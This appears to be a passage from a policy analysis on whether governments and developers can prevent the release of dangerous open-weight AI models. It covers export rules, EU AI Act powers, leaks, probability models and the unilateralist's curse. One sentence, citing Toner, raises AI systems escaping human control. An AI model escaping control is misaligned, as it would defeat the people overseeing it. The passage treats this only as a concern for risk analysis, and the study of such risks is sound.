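Alibaba launched its newest flagship without weights after the draft came out, but commercial reasons or fear of cyberattacks could explain that decision equally well. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion parameters put it well past the size test. It apparently did so after the registration duty began, which suggests that officials were not using the duty to stop open releases. The draft may even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the licences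 begin, because anything already public will stay exempt.

### American law and published weights

The main American export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, don't apply to technology or software that is already "published", which includes anything posted on a public website without limits on passing it on. The AI Diffusion Framework kept this exemption. It would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but not of open-weight models. Under such a rule, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them.

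Congress could ban the publication of weights, but the ban might not survive in court. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. Federal judges in California agreed with him that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court decided. Weights are harder to defend as speech because people don't write or read them as they do code, and courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects them.

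The American government can act quickly against a closed model, as it did in June 2026 when its export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That worked only because Anthropic had never published the weights.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in controlling American open models. An executive order signed in June lets the government examine some models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies how the testing would work. The plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Submitting a model is voluntary. People familiar with the plan said the government might review open models later if their capabilities jumped.

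In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance intervened to have Nvidia reinstate Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

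Chinese open models worry American officials more, but the measures under discussion would not stop their release. The administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure rule could reduce demand for the models, but anyone could still download them.

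### The European Union's powers

The European Union's powers are the clearest of those already in force. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine those that refuse. It can also test a model and demand safeguards if the results raise serious concern about systemic risk. These powers cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

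These powers mostly take effect too late to prevent a release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its release. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an assessment, and a recall can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

A developer could also exclude Europeans and publish elsewhere. Meta's Llama 4 licence gave companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but people there could still get the files. The Commission has far more influence over Mistral, whose staff and main business are in Europe, than over a foreign developer that can leave the market.

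### Training abroad and moving headquarters

Moonshot trains on rented computing, much of it overseas, and is looking for more in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. China's draft doesn't make clear whether publishing a model trained this way would count as an export. The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and weights produced in a European data centre may never have been in China. Moonshot would still have to send abroad code that its engineers wrote in Beijing, which might itself count as an export. The government could also pressure the company directly, because its leaders and staff live in China.

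Training abroad also involves other governments. The American rule of November 2026 covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Operators that already do so may need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and officials will decide case by case. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027.

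This gives the United States influence over whether Moonshot can train a model, but not over what Moonshot does with the finished weights, although officials could in principle make permission depend on keeping them private. That influence varies by developer and may not last. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and American rules will matter less if those systems become reliable enough for long training runs.

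Moving a company's headquarters may not remove it from its home government's control either. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk argues that the draft would make this a general rule by requiring a licence for a change to foreign control even if the company had left China.

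People who leave without taking any files are harder to control. A team that resigns and trains a new model from scratch in another country answers mainly to the government there. Mistral's founders did much the same when they started their company in Paris, which gave France a capable developer. This takes a long time, even for experienced people.

### Anonymous uploads

Licensing depends on someone applying for a licence. An employee who posts weights anonymously won't apply, and the government may learn about the release at the same time as everyone else. Investigating and punishing the leaker doesn't undo the release. Governments could order hosting sites to take the file down, but the LLaMA leak didn't depend on a hosting site.

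A developer whose government had refused it permission to release a model could also leak the model anonymously and blame an insider, and officials might struggle to prove otherwise. A government can reduce both risks by requiring good security before a model is finished, but it would then have to inspect developers during training as well as check their releases.

### One decision for many developers

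Five developers near the frontier usually publish their best models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese, Nvidia is American and Mistral is French. If Beijing refused to license covered models, it could stop the three Chinese developers at once, but the other two answer to different governments. An agreement between the United States and China alone would reach 11 of the 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP. It would leave out France and Saudi Arabia, as well as the Emirates and South Korea.

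The same power could increase releases. A government that wanted its country's models to spread abroad could press companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which now keep their best models private, to publish them. Companies with a licence might do less checking themselves, since they could point to the government's approval. And a ministry that wrongly judged a type of model safe would make that mistake for every developer it licensed, whereas companies deciding separately might not all get it wrong. The licensed developers' chances of releasing would then rise and fall together, so treating the 13 as independent would give the wrong odds.

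## The probability of at least one release

The simplest way to estimate the chance of at least one release is to assume that each developer decides independently. This assumption is wrong enough to affect the estimate, but it gives a baseline for measuring the effects of governments, shared pressures, theft and time.

### The formula

Take a model with a particular dangerous capability and a fixed period, such as one year. Each developer that has such a model has some probability of publishing its weights in that period, written *p*₁ for the first developer, *p*₂ for the second and so on. The capability stays private only if all of them hold back. If they decide independently, the chance of that is the product of each one's chance of holding back, so:

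P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose each of 12 developers has a 5 per cent chance of publishing its weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is 46 per cent. With 13 developers, the estimate for late 2026, it would be 49 per cent. With 22, the top of the central forecast for the end of 2028, it would be 68 per cent.

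Real developers differ far more than this. The next table uses three groups loosely based on developers' release records. The probabilities are invented for illustration and don't describe any named company.

| Illustrative group | Developers | Chance that each publishes | Chance that the whole group holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1% | 95% |
| Willing | 6 | 30% | 12% |
| Undecided | 4 | 10% | 66% |

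Multiplying the last column gives about a 7 per cent chance of no release, so the chance of at least one is about 93 per cent. Changing one group at a time shows how much each group affects that figure.

| Change | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Remove the five cautious developers | 92% |
| Remove two of the six willing developers | 85% |
| Cut the willing developers' chance from 30% to 15% | 76% |
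| Cut the willing developers' chance from 30% to 5% | 54% |
| Remove all six willing developers | 38% |

### Willingness and head count

Removing a third of the developers lowers the probability of at least one release by only one percentage point if they are the cautious ones. One developer with a 30 per cent chance of publishing adds about as much risk as 35 developers with a 1 per cent chance each, because there is about a 70 per cent chance that all 35 would hold back. A count of capable developers does not distinguish between a company that has never published a model and one that always does.

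An average hides differences between developers. If one developer is certain to publish its weights and 14 others never would, the average chance is about 7 per cent. Assigning that average to all 15 would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one release, when the actual chance is 100 per cent.

The number of developers matters more when they are all about equally cautious. If 15 developers each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing weights, the chance of at least one release is 14 per cent. With 30 developers, it is 26 per cent. Growth in the number of developers would therefore most weaken a limit on releases that had already persuaded the willing developers to hold back.

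### When decisions are linked

Suppose one government has authority over all six willing developers and an 80 per cent chance of blocking them all. If it blocks them, only the other nine can publish, and the chance of a release is 38 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 93 per cent, as before. The overall chance of a release is 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 93, or about 49 per cent.

Now suppose six governments each have authority over one willing developer, and each has a separate 80 per cent chance of blocking it. Every willing developer still has a 6 per cent chance of publishing, the same as under the single government, but the total is 57 per cent because any of the six governments could fail. The risk under one government is more concentrated, though, because a single failure leaves all six developers free to publish.

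Shared causes can also raise every developer's odds of release at the same time. Lawfare points out that a company that delays a release for more careful testing may be overtaken by a less cautious rival, and every developer faces that pressure. The industry letter of July 2026 may have had a similar effect by making open release more respectable. A release by one developer also gives the others less reason to hold back. A serious attack using an open model would make all of them less likely to release weights.

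To see how linked decisions affect the total, suppose the willing developers' 30 per cent is an average of two equally likely futures. In a permissive one, each has a 50 per cent chance of publishing, and at least one release is 99 per cent likely. In a cautious one, each has a 10 per cent chance, and at least one release is 67 per cent likely. The two futures average 83 per cent, ten points below the independent estimate. If each developer's average chance stays the same, linked decisions make at least one release less likely, because releases are concentrated in the same futures. But if a shared pressure raises the average, the total goes up. For the 12 equal developers, raising each one's chance from 5 to 15 per cent would raise the total from 46 to 86 per cent.

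The probability that at least one developer releases its weights is at least as high as the probability for the developer most likely to do so, and no higher than the sum of all the developers' probabilities. For 12 developers with a 5 per cent chance each, the range is 5 to 60 per cent. Narrowing it requires some knowledge of how the developers' decisions are linked.

### Release as a yearly rate

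The probability of a release depends on the period considered, since a developer that withholds its weights this year can still publish them next year. It is therefore easier to treat release as a rate. Commey does this for every way someone might get a withheld model, including theft, leaks, distillation and a rival's release. If the rates are constant and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait until someone gets the model is one divided by the total.

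A developer with a yearly chance *p* of publishing its weights has a release rate of −ln(1 − *p*) a year, slightly more than *p* when *p* is small. Twelve developers at 5 per cent a year have a combined rate of 0.62 a year, so the average wait for the first release is about 19 months. The table treats the chances used so far as yearly.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Average wait |
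|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 developers at 5% | 46% | 71% | 84% | 19 months |
| Three groups, willing developers at 30% | 93% | 99% | Almost 100% | Under 5 months |
| Three groups, willing developers at 5% | 54% | 79% | 90% | 15 months |

A constant rate is a simplification, since only one or two developers usually have a new capability at first. If three developers had it in the first year, six in the second and 12 in the third, each with a 5 per cent yearly chance of publishing, the chance of a release within three years would be 66 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if all 12 had it from the start. With the yearly chance fixed at 5 per cent, the result depends only on the total number of developer-years, which is 21 in the first case and 36 in the second.

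Theft and leaks add another factor for each developer, the chance that nobody publishes its weights without permission. Assume that each of the 15 developers has a 3 per cent chance a year of an unauthorised release, again an invented figure. The one-year total then rises from 93 to 95 per cent if the willing developers each have a 30 per cent chance of publishing, and from 54 to 71 per cent if they each have a 5 per cent chance. If no developer published deliberately, the chance of a release would still be 37 per cent. Preventing theft and leaks therefore lowers the total most when developers are unlikely to publish deliberately.

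### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may publish a harmful model without being reckless. In 1979 staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it, and all had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that publication would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to introduce a general problem. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member with the most favourable opinion of it decides for the whole group.

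Suppose that releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Four developers estimate the value independently, and each wants to publish only if the release would benefit the world. Their estimates are −1.8, −1.3, −0.6 and +0.2. The average is about −0.9, close to the true value, but the fourth developer publishes because it thinks the release would do some good.

In the mathematical version, no developer is selfish or biased towards publishing, and each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a developer mistakes a release worth −1 for a good one when its error is larger than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Putting 16 per cent into the formula for equal odds gives a chance of release of 29 per cent with two developers, about 50 per cent with four and 89 per cent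 with 13.

Commercial motives make a harmful release more likely. If publishing also brings each developer a private benefit worth half a unit, the chance that at least one of four developers makes a harmful release rises from 50 to 77 per cent. Shared information can reduce the chance, because developers that rely on the same safety tests tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, four developers would be no more likely to publish than one, and the chance of a harmful release without the private benefit would fall from 50 to 16 per cent.

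### Three remedies and a reverse case

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. One is to share their data and reasoning before deciding. This may not produce agreement, and it can backfire if the information is what some of them want to keep private.

Developers can also adjust their own standards without talking to each other. A developer that is about to publish should ask how much the release is likely to be worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Experienced bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own estimate because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. If true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two developers is to publish only when their estimate is above 0.54. For four, the threshold is about 1. At that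 threshold, the chance that at least one of four developers publishes a model worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance that at least one publishes a model worth +1 falls from almost 100 to about 94 per cent.

The third approach is for developers to follow a law, an established custom or a vote instead of each deciding alone. If five developers each acted alone, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one would publish the model worth −1. A majority vote would approve it only 3 per cent of the time. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. National laws are less reliable for AI models because developers work in several countries. If each government decides for its own developers,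 the one most in favour of a release determines what happens.

The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block something. If a release would be worth +1 and all five developers have to approve it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly objects. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore lead to too few useful releases instead of too many harmful ones. A treaty limiting releases would also be hard to conclude if it took effect only after every state with a capable developer had ratified it, because one mistaken or self-interested government could prevent it.

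History is a harder problem for the argument, because many advances came from people who defied the consensus. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and that deferring to the consensus would not clearly have made the past better. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped to balance it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the argument, relies on their concession. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also considered whether conformity could help groups that are already powerful. That worry applies here, because a few closed companies that agreed to withhold their models would also be protecting their own market.

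*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a narrower objection, that the curse is not a collective action problem for every kind of agent. People who account for their own fallibility act more cautiously, as the thresholds above show. But this solves the problem only if developers adjust, and a developer that expects its rivals to publish anyway has little reason to.

The historical objection is also weaker for model weights than for most ideas, because developers cannot take back released weights the way scientists can correct a wrong theory after publishing it. This supports a high threshold for releasing the most capable models, but it does not imply that developers should seek their rivals' approval for every release.

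### If an equal model is already public

The formula gives the chance of the first release at a given level of capability, but it is of little use for estimating the harm done by the second or tenth. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get, and that releases that go beyond the best closed models need the most scrutiny.

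OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave more weight than earlier OpenAI assessments to what the release would add to existing models, because OpenAI could do little once the weights were out. The paper compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well. The paper still concluded that the release could add some new biological capabilities.

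Commey calculates the capability that a release adds for someone by a given date as its usefulness to them multiplied by the chance that they would not have found a substitute by then. At his assumed rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after one year and 15 per cent after two. People who can download the weights may also be unable to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips working together to run Kimi K3, far more than most individuals could obtain.

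This objection is correct for a single release but less convincing for a series. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds a little risk and the total eventually becomes unacceptable. If each of ten successive models were 5 per cent more capable than the one before, the tenth would be 63 per cent more capable than the model that preceded the first. The calculation should therefore estimate when someone will publish a model that crosses a fixed level of capability, because comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss the crossing.

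### What delay is worth

Even if the chance of release approaches 100 per cent within a few years, delaying it may still be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that a given level of AI capability will spread, because it gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She concludes that trying to prevent this indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls and still fail. But she values the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments can use it to repair critical software, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Slowing the spread or predicting the capability earlier would give them more time.

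A version of Commey's calculation shows how much that time could help defenders. If defenders finish their preparations at a constant rate, the chance that they finish before the first release is their rate divided by the sum of their rate and the release rate. The table applies this formula to the three illustrative groups.

| | Willing developers at 30% a year | Willing developers at 5% a year |
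|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first release | Under 5 months | 15 months |
| Defenders finish first if they need 5 months on average | 48% | 75% |
| Defenders finish first if they need 2 years on average | 16% | 39% |

A release is almost certain in the long run in both columns. Lowering the willing developers' odds of releasing still gives the faster defenders a three-in-four chance of finishing first, and more than doubles the slower defenders' chance. The benefit depends on defenders using the time. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed at most one time in nine.

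Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, or to several new threats arriving within a few years. In those cases a delay of 15 months may not be enough.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that restraint could also grow stronger over time. The post predicts that governments will ignore the danger until a first serious attack and then ban open weights quickly, before the attacks become catastrophic. It acknowledges that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. A ban would also prevent only new releases, so the model used in the attack and any others already published would remain available. Waiting for a warning therefore makes sense only if none of the models public by then could cause a catastrophe.

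### Agreements that outlast a defection

Many treaties survive violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews several for lessons on how an AI agreement might end. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The Biological Weapons Convention has kept all its members, although Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, ended when Japan gave notice after several parties had broken its terms or its spirit.

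A limit on releases could survive a defection in the same way. It would have failed for the published capability but could still cover stronger models, and if it fails at one of three capability levels, it has still delayed releases at the other two. Barnett makes a related distinction, classing a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

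Whether the agreement lasts also depends on how much a defector gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two rival states to argue that an agreement is more stable when defecting first brings less advantage. It also argues that the other side can respond at once if it detects the defection. Open releases are easy to detect because they are public. But retaliating in kind would mean publishing another model, which harms everyone, so parties to a limit on releases would need some other penalty, such as cutting off the defector's access to chips.

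### Results that hold for many inputs

All the probabilities here are guesses, and nobody has enough data to replace them. Figures such as 93 or 54 per cent are useful only for comparing cases.

If the odds for the other two groups are unchanged, the chance of at least one release within a year stays between 76 and 99 per cent as the odds for each willing developer vary from 15 to 50 per cent. Over a longer period, fewer developers are needed to make a release more likely than not. Three independent developers, each with only an 8 per cent chance per year, would have a 53 per cent chance of producing at least one release within three years, even if no other developer released its weights.

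To keep the yearly chance of a release below 10 per cent, including leaks and theft, 13 independent developers would need an average chance below about 0.8 per cent each, and 22 would need an average below about 0.5 per cent. Developers' present records are far worse than that, so a limit on releases that depends on separate voluntary decisions would probably fail within a few years at any capability that many developers can reach.

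If developers decide independently, reducing the odds that the most willing ones release their weights always lowers the total probability of a release and lengthens the average wait for one. Putting those developers under one government has a much less certain effect, because a government that preferred openness could raise the total probability instead.
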